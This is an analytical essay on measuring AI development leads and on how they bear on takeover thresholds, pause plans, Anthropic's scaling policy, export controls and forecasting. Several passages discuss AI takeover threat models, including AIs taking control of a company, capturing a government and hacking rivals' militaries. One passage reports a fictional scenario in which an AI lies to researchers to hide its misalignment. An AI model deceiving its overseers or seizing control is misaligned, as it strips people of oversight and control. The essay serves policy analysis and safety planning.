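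If power depends on the lead in ideas, a leader whose time lead shrinks isn't necessarily getting weaker. In the earlier example, the leader has 290 ideas and the rival has 200. The leader finds a tenth of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research.

| Measure | At the start | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time lead | about 2½ years | about 4 months |
| Ideas lead | 90 | 113 |
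| Leader's stock of ideas, as a multiple of the rival's | 1.45 | 1.04 |

The lead in exclusive ideas has grown but is still far short of 900 ideas, so Kokotajlo's correction holds on either measure. If power depends on time to catch up, the leader loses most of its advantage. It keeps that advantage if power depends on exclusive ideas, but doesn't gain nearly enough for a takeover.

If each idea adds the same fixed amount to a project's strength, the last row of the table is the relevant measure. The leader's advantage over its rival then falls from 45% to 4%, even though its lead in ideas has grown. But ideas may multiply one another's effects. If each further exclusive idea makes the leader 1% stronger, 90 of them make it 2.4 times as strong as its rival, and 113 make it 3.1 times as strong. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on combined improvements suggest that the real effect is somewhere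 between adding and multiplying.

Kokotajlo proposed a historical test. If power depends on the number of exclusive ideas, the lead needed to conquer the world, in years, should have halved each time the number of ideas produced per year doubled.

The test would be hard to carry out because a historian would have to count ideas across centuries and judge the outcome of wars that never took place, such as Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. The result also couldn't show whether power depends on the ideas lead or the time lead adjusted for pace, because both predict the same fall in the number of years needed. It could only count against the view that the same number of years is enough for decisive power in every period.

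The atomic bomb is a poor example of an ideas lead. Soviet spies already had the American design in 1945, so any power the United States had over the Soviet Union came from having the only bombs and the only plants that could make their fuel.

### A company with 30% of the research

The model behind the table can also test Kokotajlo's remaining claim, that 30% of the relevant research would probably be enough for a company. In it, the ideas lead grows by a factor of

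s^p

where s is the factor by which the leader's progress speeds up and p is the share of its new ideas that it finds itself. For a company with a share of 30%, a tenfold speed-up doubles the ideas lead from 90 to 180, and a hundredfold speed-up raises it to about 360. It would reach 900 only after progress had become more than 2,000 times as fast. A company that found half of its new ideas itself would get there with a hundredfold speed-up.

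Kokotajlo's claim about 30% is therefore hard to reconcile with his 30-year threshold, unless the company starts with a lead of much more than three years. The claim fits a lower threshold better. If exclusive ideas worth five years of progress at the old pace were enough, the company would need only 150 of them, and a tenfold speed-up would give it more than that.

A lower threshold may be reasonable for the kind of takeover he had in mind. He imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism aided by advanced technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by fighting a war against the United States. By then, AIs the company had built or bought would probably have taken control of the company itself. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but he did not think a company could do so.

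A general lead in AI is a poor measure of whether a company could capture a government, since that depends mainly on skill in persuasion and politics. One reader suggested using economic power as an upper limit, because an AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by force alone. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills that might lead to a takeover and find a separate measure for each.

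### When an early lead keeps growing

Under the measures discussed so far, a big enough lead gives power. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks instead whether a lead will grow or fade. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies.

His model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Some versions add a gap in other capital. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a technology gap of 0.69 means that the leader's technology is twice as good. Once any outside advantages have faded and as long as hardware is plentiful, the model comes down to two equations:

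dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here x is the gap in technology and z the gap in use. The gap in technology closes at the rate a, as the follower imitates the leader, and the gap in use closes at the rate b. With a at 0.14 a year and nothing else at work, the technology gap halves in about five years. β describes how much the leader's technology improves through wider use, which brings data and experience, and ρ how much better technology leads to wider use. If a and b are both positive, the gaps close when

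a × b > β × ρ

In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Because a × b (0.0625) is much larger than β × ρ (0.005), imitation makes the two blocs equal again. In another, a and b are 0.2 and β and ρ are 0.9, so a × b (0.04) is much smaller than β × ρ (0.81). The gaps widen, even though the follower copies the leader's technology quickly and AI doesn't speed up AI research. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a becomes negative and the gaps widen whatever the other values are.

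A shortage of hardware holds the leader back at first, because it can't use more AI than its chips can run. But the leader also has more income to spend on chips. Let c be the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself, and μ the strength with which a gap in income widens it. If capital adjusts quickly, the main condition for the gaps to widen is

β × μ > a × (c − μ)

With a and c at 0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The shortage then protects the leader, because the follower lacks the resources to build as fast. This can happen even if the follower learns most of the leader's ideas.

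Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started with advantages that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before they began to fade. The table shows the results after 20 years.

| Length of the head start | Speed of investment | Gaps close | Hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 62% |
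| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 58% |

In the remaining simulations, the gaps were widening but incomes did not yet differ by a factor of a hundred. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on how strong imitation and reinforcement are, while the size of the early lead affects how far ahead the leader is by a given date.

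The percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions, so they are not probabilities of what will happen. Sytsma drew the value of *a* evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so in five-eighths of the simulations AI research reinforced itself by assumption. AI research reinforced itself in about 96% of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. In the other 82, the leader nearly always got that far by reinvesting its income in hardware. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, and it leaves out alliances.

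Even in these simulations, dominance took a long time. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that a hundredfold income gap took a median of about ten years to develop if AI research reinforces itself, and about 14.5 years if it doesn't. The fastest cases took about three years. He notes that the model covers income and doesn't show who would win a war.

The article also explains why the ideas lead and the time lead may both fail to show whether a lead gives decisive power. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to match American models with far less computing power. But a follower that closes the gap in models may still have fewer data centres and use AI less widely. If those gaps keep growing, it can fall further behind in income while its models stay level with the leader's.

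### Turning a lead into weapons

An AI that can design better weapons gives its owner little military power until someone builds them. Building is slow. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A lead of six months may seem worthless by comparison, but the rival has to build as well. If the leader needs C(L) years to turn a new capability into weapons and the rival needs C(F) years, the leader will be the only one with the weapons for

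T + C(F) − C(L)

years. If both need three years, a lead of six months still gives the leader six months alone. If the rival needs only two years, it will have the weapons six months before the leader does, much as Britain overtook Japan and the United States with HMS Dreadnought. One of Kokotajlo's readers thought that a better design gave little advantage in the battleship era. Every country with enough shipyards switched to the new type of ship, and the arms race started again from scratch.

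Long construction times also give a rival more opportunity to steal the designs, find allies or attack first. A leader is therefore in the strongest position if it can use its advantage without building anything. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a fast takeoff, partly because superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had widely deployed its new AI systems.

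He also claims that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched. Most of the methods he describes would take much longer than hacking because they require building hardware, such as millions of tiny drones, better sensors to find submarines, and thousands of interceptors for every missile. Robot factories might speed up production, but building them would also take time. A lead of a few months is therefore more likely to be enough for a cyberattack than for disarming a nuclear power.

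The leader also has to control what it has built. KatjaGrace notes that an AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity combined and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, if many parties each controlled copies of it. Selling a technology usually spreads control in this way, but a developer that sells access through its own servers keeps more control because it can cut customers off.

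### Six months when AI does the research

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. If 30 years of progress took three years, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. If those 30 years took only six months, the same lead would equal all 30.

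For AI itself, Sytsma cites Eth and Davidson (2025), who estimate that better software has recently doubled effective compute about every six months and think that automating AI research could shorten this to one or two months. The table shows how many times as much effective compute better software gives a leader who is six months ahead.

| Time in which software doubles effective compute | Leader's advantage if the lead stays at six months | Leader's advantage if the lead shrinks as fast as the doubling time |
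|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

The middle column applies if each side has to automate its own research, and the last column applies if both get the same AI researchers on the same day. Leaks would put the result between the two columns.

Sytsma assumes that rivals learn a great deal. Of a fourfold speed-up in software, he counts only half as relevant to the quality of a bloc's technology, and assumes that only a quarter of the extra speed remains as a difference between the blocs. This gives

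0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

a year, where 1.4 is the present growth rate of software efficiency. He uses the result as the upper limit for how strongly the technology gap reinforces itself.

Both fractions are guesses, and the conversion is questionable. If the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's by a constant amount, a logarithmic gap widens by the same amount every year, but in Sytsma's equation it widens faster as it grows. The two rates are equal when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that, the equation makes the gap widen too fast, which may be one reason so many of his simulations end in extreme inequality.

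A 64-fold advantage in effective compute also looks smaller when measured by what a model can do. By Mertens and colleagues' formula, 64 times the computing power multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by about four. A model that answered half the questions correctly would improve to about 80%. The difference could be larger on long or difficult tasks, where a weaker model may fail completely.

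Kokotajlo's threshold is hard to meet even with automated research, since a six-month lead meets it only if progress is 60 times as fast as the industrial pace. Forethought's estimates can't be compared with his directly because their baseline is the recent pace of AI, which is already much faster than industrial progress. If AI software made ten years of progress in one year, which Forethought considers possible but unlikely, a six-month lead would be worth five years of AI progress at the recent pace. Whether that would be enough for a takeover depends on how much of the software progress carries over to weapons, factories and political influence, which the estimates don't cover.

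## How do plans, policies and forecasts use a lead?

A lead can be useful even if it is too short for a takeover. A developer six months ahead could pause development, study its newest system for dangerous behaviour and fix what it finds before a rival catches up. Governments use leads to decide which chips companies may export, and forecasters bet on leads. Whether a plan works may depend on how the lead is measured.

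### A budget of months

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) treats a lead as time that its owner can use for safety work. Misalignment means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Under Plan A, countries cooperate and give safety work about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on the problem with limited computing power, and under Plan E, hardly anyone does. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are judgements, and they don't isolate the value of time, because the plans with less time also have less political will behind them.

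*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed version of Plan C by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. In it, rivals would overtake the leader within one to 12 months. The leader keeps making its AIs more capable until they can take over AI research and safety work from people, then stops and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It waits until then because more capable AIs can do more safety work in a month. The leader also saves part of its lead because the AIs will need time to develop their successors safely. Even so, Greenblatt and Larsen consider an AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome.

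The plan depends on the leader-stops lag (the time a follower needs to reach a halted leader) on the day the pause begins, which may be very different from today's. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that by then AI will have multiplied the work of AI researchers at least threefold. If the whole industry has such tools and progress becomes three times as fast, a six-month lead shrinks to two months.

The loss would matter less if safety research also became three times as fast, since two months would then be enough for six months' work. But Greenblatt and Larsen think people's ability to check and understand the AIs' results will probably limit the pace. If half of a six-month programme still has to go at human speed, the whole programme would take four months, twice the time available.

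*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland with two endings, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that has to decide whether to slow down. Early on, other companies are three to nine months behind. Later, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its misalignment. At this point, the evidence is "speculative but frightening", China is only a few months behind, and the decision-makers would lose power by slowing down.

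OpenBrain's cautious option is to go back to a less capable model, which uses up more of its lead than a halt would. A company that is 7 points ahead on the ECI and returns to a model 3.5 points weaker loses half its lead before the pause begins.

### A six-month lead and a six-month pause

In the earlier example, the leader has 160 points on the ECI, and the follower has 153 and is six months behind on the backward-looking lag. The follower has gained 14 points in the past year, and the leader decides to pause for six months. The table shows how the pause might go.

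| What the follower does during the pause | Time to reach 160 | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 14 points a year through its own research | 6 months | Level |
| Doubles its pace to 28 points a year | 3 months | Follower 7 points ahead |
| Slows to 10.5 points a year | 8 months | Leader 1.8 points ahead |
| Gains 14 points a year and steals secrets worth 3.5 points after two months | 3 months | Follower 3.5 points ahead |
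| Loses help from the leader, which had provided half its progress | 8.3 months | Leader 1.5 points ahead |
| Loses that help but doubles its own research | 4.9 months | Follower 1.3 points ahead |

The last two rows use Gan's formula. At the start, the follower gains 7 points a year from its own research and 7 from copying. Because the gains from copying shrink, the leader gets more than two extra months if the follower's own research doesn't speed up.

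To be a month ahead when it resumes, the leader can pause for about seven months if the follower loses its help, but for only two if the follower doubles its pace. The leader can't easily find out which case it is in, and the next model it sees from the follower may already score 160. It would be safer to end the pause when the follower reaches a chosen score than on a fixed date, but the leader would then need information about the follower's unreleased models.

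The ideas lead does not help set the length of the pause, because the follower could reach 160 by buying chips, without learning any of the leader's secrets.

Greenblatt and Larsen describe one situation in which a leader gives up almost nothing by slowing down early. If American security is poor and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods, slowing the leader also slows the follower. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, while the follower gains only 2 from its own research and copies at a rate of δ = 1 in Gan's model. The gap settles at 12 points. A three-month pause cuts the gap to 8.9 points, but a year after the leader resumes, the gap is back up to 10.9. If the follower instead made all its progress by itself, at the leader's pace, the leader would not regain the 3.5 points lost in a three-month pause.

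In that situation, they suggest, American companies might go as fast as China would by default. If this means the pace of China's own research, the gap in Gan's model shrinks towards zero. The leader would then use up its lead gradually instead of in one pause.

### What Anthropic means by a significant lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a lead in its rules for pausing. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development.

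*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes another justification for the change. Under the old rules, a model that crossed a higher capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

The new commitment applies when Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

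In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's working threshold for "highly capable" was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. But the appendix that contains the commitment doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", or give a number of months or points for either. Version 3.4, from July 2026, kept the same wording. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the commitment applies and will have to use its judgement.

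The missing definition of a significant lead could determine whether Anthropic pauses at all. Suppose competitors would need six months to match Anthropic if it stopped. Anthropic could pause for five months if a significant lead means more than one month, or for three months if it means more than three. If it means more than six months, Anthropic wouldn't have to pause.

The condition about competitors depends on when one of them will reach a given level, so a backward-looking lag could give the wrong answer. For example, a competitor's best public model may be six months behind while its next one, a month from completion, already meets the threshold. A score gap could also mislead, because a competitor might need six months or six weeks to gain 7 points.

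The commitment applies only if there is "clear evidence", but a change in Anthropic's belief is enough to end it. A company that isn't sure how far ahead it is would therefore seldom have to wait.

The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the commitments leave out the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safety measures. It presumes that Anthropic would proceed if it thought its own precautions were sufficiently better. The objection has some force because OpenAI and Anthropic have traded the top ECI score since December 2025. Under a separate commitment, if every competitor near the threshold has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay its models until it can, even without a lead.

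In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In version 3.4 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which also leaves the decision to the company.

### From chip generations to months

The United States government used to count its lead over China in chip technology in generations, and tried to stay a couple ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country must maintain "as large of a lead as possible". A month later the government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

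A lead measured in chip generations is a gap in level. Two generations equal four years if a new one appears every two years, but only two years if one appears every year. So a government that sticks to a two-generation lead while the industry speeds up accepts a shorter lead in time without changing its policy. Aiming for the largest possible lead avoids this problem but sets no number, so officials can't tell when they have reached the goal or whether another month of lead is worth the lost sales.

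The argument has since moved to older chips. Supporters of selling them say that Chinese companies would otherwise build up their own chip industry, and that it is better to keep them dependent on American technology. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's newest generation when the government allowed the company to sell it to approved Chinese customers. But a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. If an older chip does a third of the work of a newer one, three older chips can replace it, though they use more space and electricity. A rival's progress depends on its total computing power, which can't be judged from chip generations alone.

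Anthropic's *2028* (2026) disagrees with the supporters of chip exports to China. It argues that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, and that better methods don't replace it, because finding them also takes many experiments on many chips. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On this view, chip exports would give Chinese developers more computing power and also help them find better methods.

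Anthropic says only that the current American lead in models is "at least several months". Its figure of 12 to 24 months comes from one of two scenarios for 2028. In that scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls, disrupted distillation and sped up AI adoption, and China has no models comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, the United States has failed to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

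Anthropic also cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. To estimate how many months of lead this might give, suppose the leading developers in each country have computing power in the same ratio and equally good methods. The calculation that gave about eight months for a fivefold advantage then gives these results.

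| Yearly growth of the Chinese developer's computing power | Time lead if efficiency triples each year | Time lead if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold, the recent rate for notable models | 11 months | 8 months |
| Twofold | 16 months | 10 months |
| None | 26 months | 12 months |

An 11-fold advantage in chips thus gives a lead of 12 to 24 months only under some of these assumptions. A lead that long is more likely if the controls also slow the growth of Chinese computing power, and if methods improve slowly. Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI research, which would shorten the lead if Chinese developers benefited too. American developers might also have better methods as well as more chips, which would lengthen it. The 11-fold ratio compares whole countries, so the ratio between the two leading developers may be quite different.

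Sceptics and supporters of export controls can both cite the short Chinese lag of recent years. To sceptics, it suggests that the controls don't work. Anthropic says that the controls work but have gaps, and that Chinese models are close because of talent, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

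The lag alone can't settle this, because it reflects whatever chips and models Chinese developers obtained. Estimates of how much computing power they use and how much they gain from distillation would be better evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the companies it wants to restrict. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence.

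### Trading knowledge for restraint

Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have modelled a bargain in which the leader gives up part of its lead by sharing knowledge with the follower, and the follower holds back its own development in return. Whether the bargain lasts depends on the size of the lead.

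The ideas lead limits what the leader can offer, and the time lead shows how soon a follower that broke the pact could catch up. If the leader shares 60 ideas with the follower that is 90 ideas and three years behind, that follower could break the pact and reach the leader's present position in one year. If the leader shares only ten, catching up would still take two years and eight months, but ten ideas may not be enough to persuade the follower to hold back.

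A follower that is years behind would probably lose a race, so it gives up little by agreeing not to run one. If it is only a month behind, it gives up a real chance of winning, and the leader has less to offer it in return. The leader could lower its risk by sharing ideas in instalments and stopping the first time the follower breaks the agreement. It could also share methods that make systems safer but not more capable, which would not help the follower catch up.

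The time lead can also change after both sides have signed an agreement. In Gan's example of a joint pause, growing stocks of chips cut the time a cheating follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 5.7 months within two years. If the leader takes six months to detect a breach and restart its own work, it could respond in time at the start but not two years later, even though the score gap hasn't changed. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using AI to develop better ways of checking that countries keep such agreements. Faster detection would allow an agreement to work with a shorter time lead.

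### Questions that resolve on a lead

Forecasters have to decide in advance what will count as being ahead. Polymarket, a prediction market, has run questions on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month, and has settled them by the top score on LM Arena. A one-point lead counts as much as a fifty-point lead, so the odds show which company is likely to be ahead, but not by how many points or months.

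A question about months is more useful for a policy, but its wording can determine the answer. Suppose a forecaster had asked whether the best Chinese model would be less than five months behind on 1 September 2026. Kimi K3 had the highest ECI score of any Chinese model on that date. The table applies several possible rules to Kimi K3, using figures from Epoch AI and scaling01.

| Rule for measuring the lag | Months | Less than five? |
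|---|---|---|
| ECI, from K3's release back to the first model that scored higher | 4.4 | Yes |
| ECI, from K3's release back to the record just below its score | 5.3 | No |
| ECI, from 1 September back to the first model that scored higher | 5.9 | No |
| ECI, distance between trend lines | 6.1 | No |
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 | Yes |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 | No |

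A forecaster could have predicted K3's release date and abilities perfectly and still have lost the bet by misreading the rule.

Questions about a score gap have a different weakness, because one release by the leader can reverse the answer. GPT-5.5 came out a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro and raised the gap on CAISI's scale from 199 points to 460. That would have changed the answer to a question on whether V4 Pro would come within 300 points of the frontier from yes to no.

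The forward-looking lag is the hardest to ask about because nobody can measure it until the follower catches up. A forecaster can name a score and ask when the follower will reach it. For example, scaling01's projection could become the question "Will a Chinese model score at least 161 on the ECI by 7 March 2027?" The answer would be clear, but it might not show whether China had matched Claude Mythos Preview, because 161 is only an estimate of that model's score. If Epoch AI later gave Mythos Preview 164, a Chinese model with 162 would pass the test and still be behind. A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking whether a Chinese model will score at least as high as Mythos Preview in the same edition of the index.

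Anthropic's scenario for 2028 would take longer to check. If American models are 12 to 24 months ahead at the end of that year, nobody can confirm it from release dates before the end of 2029. Forecasters could measure the backward-looking lag in 2028, but they would be comparing Chinese models with American ones from 2026 or 2027. A question about how long a leader could safely pause is even harder to resolve, because a leader would have to stop and stay stopped until someone caught up.
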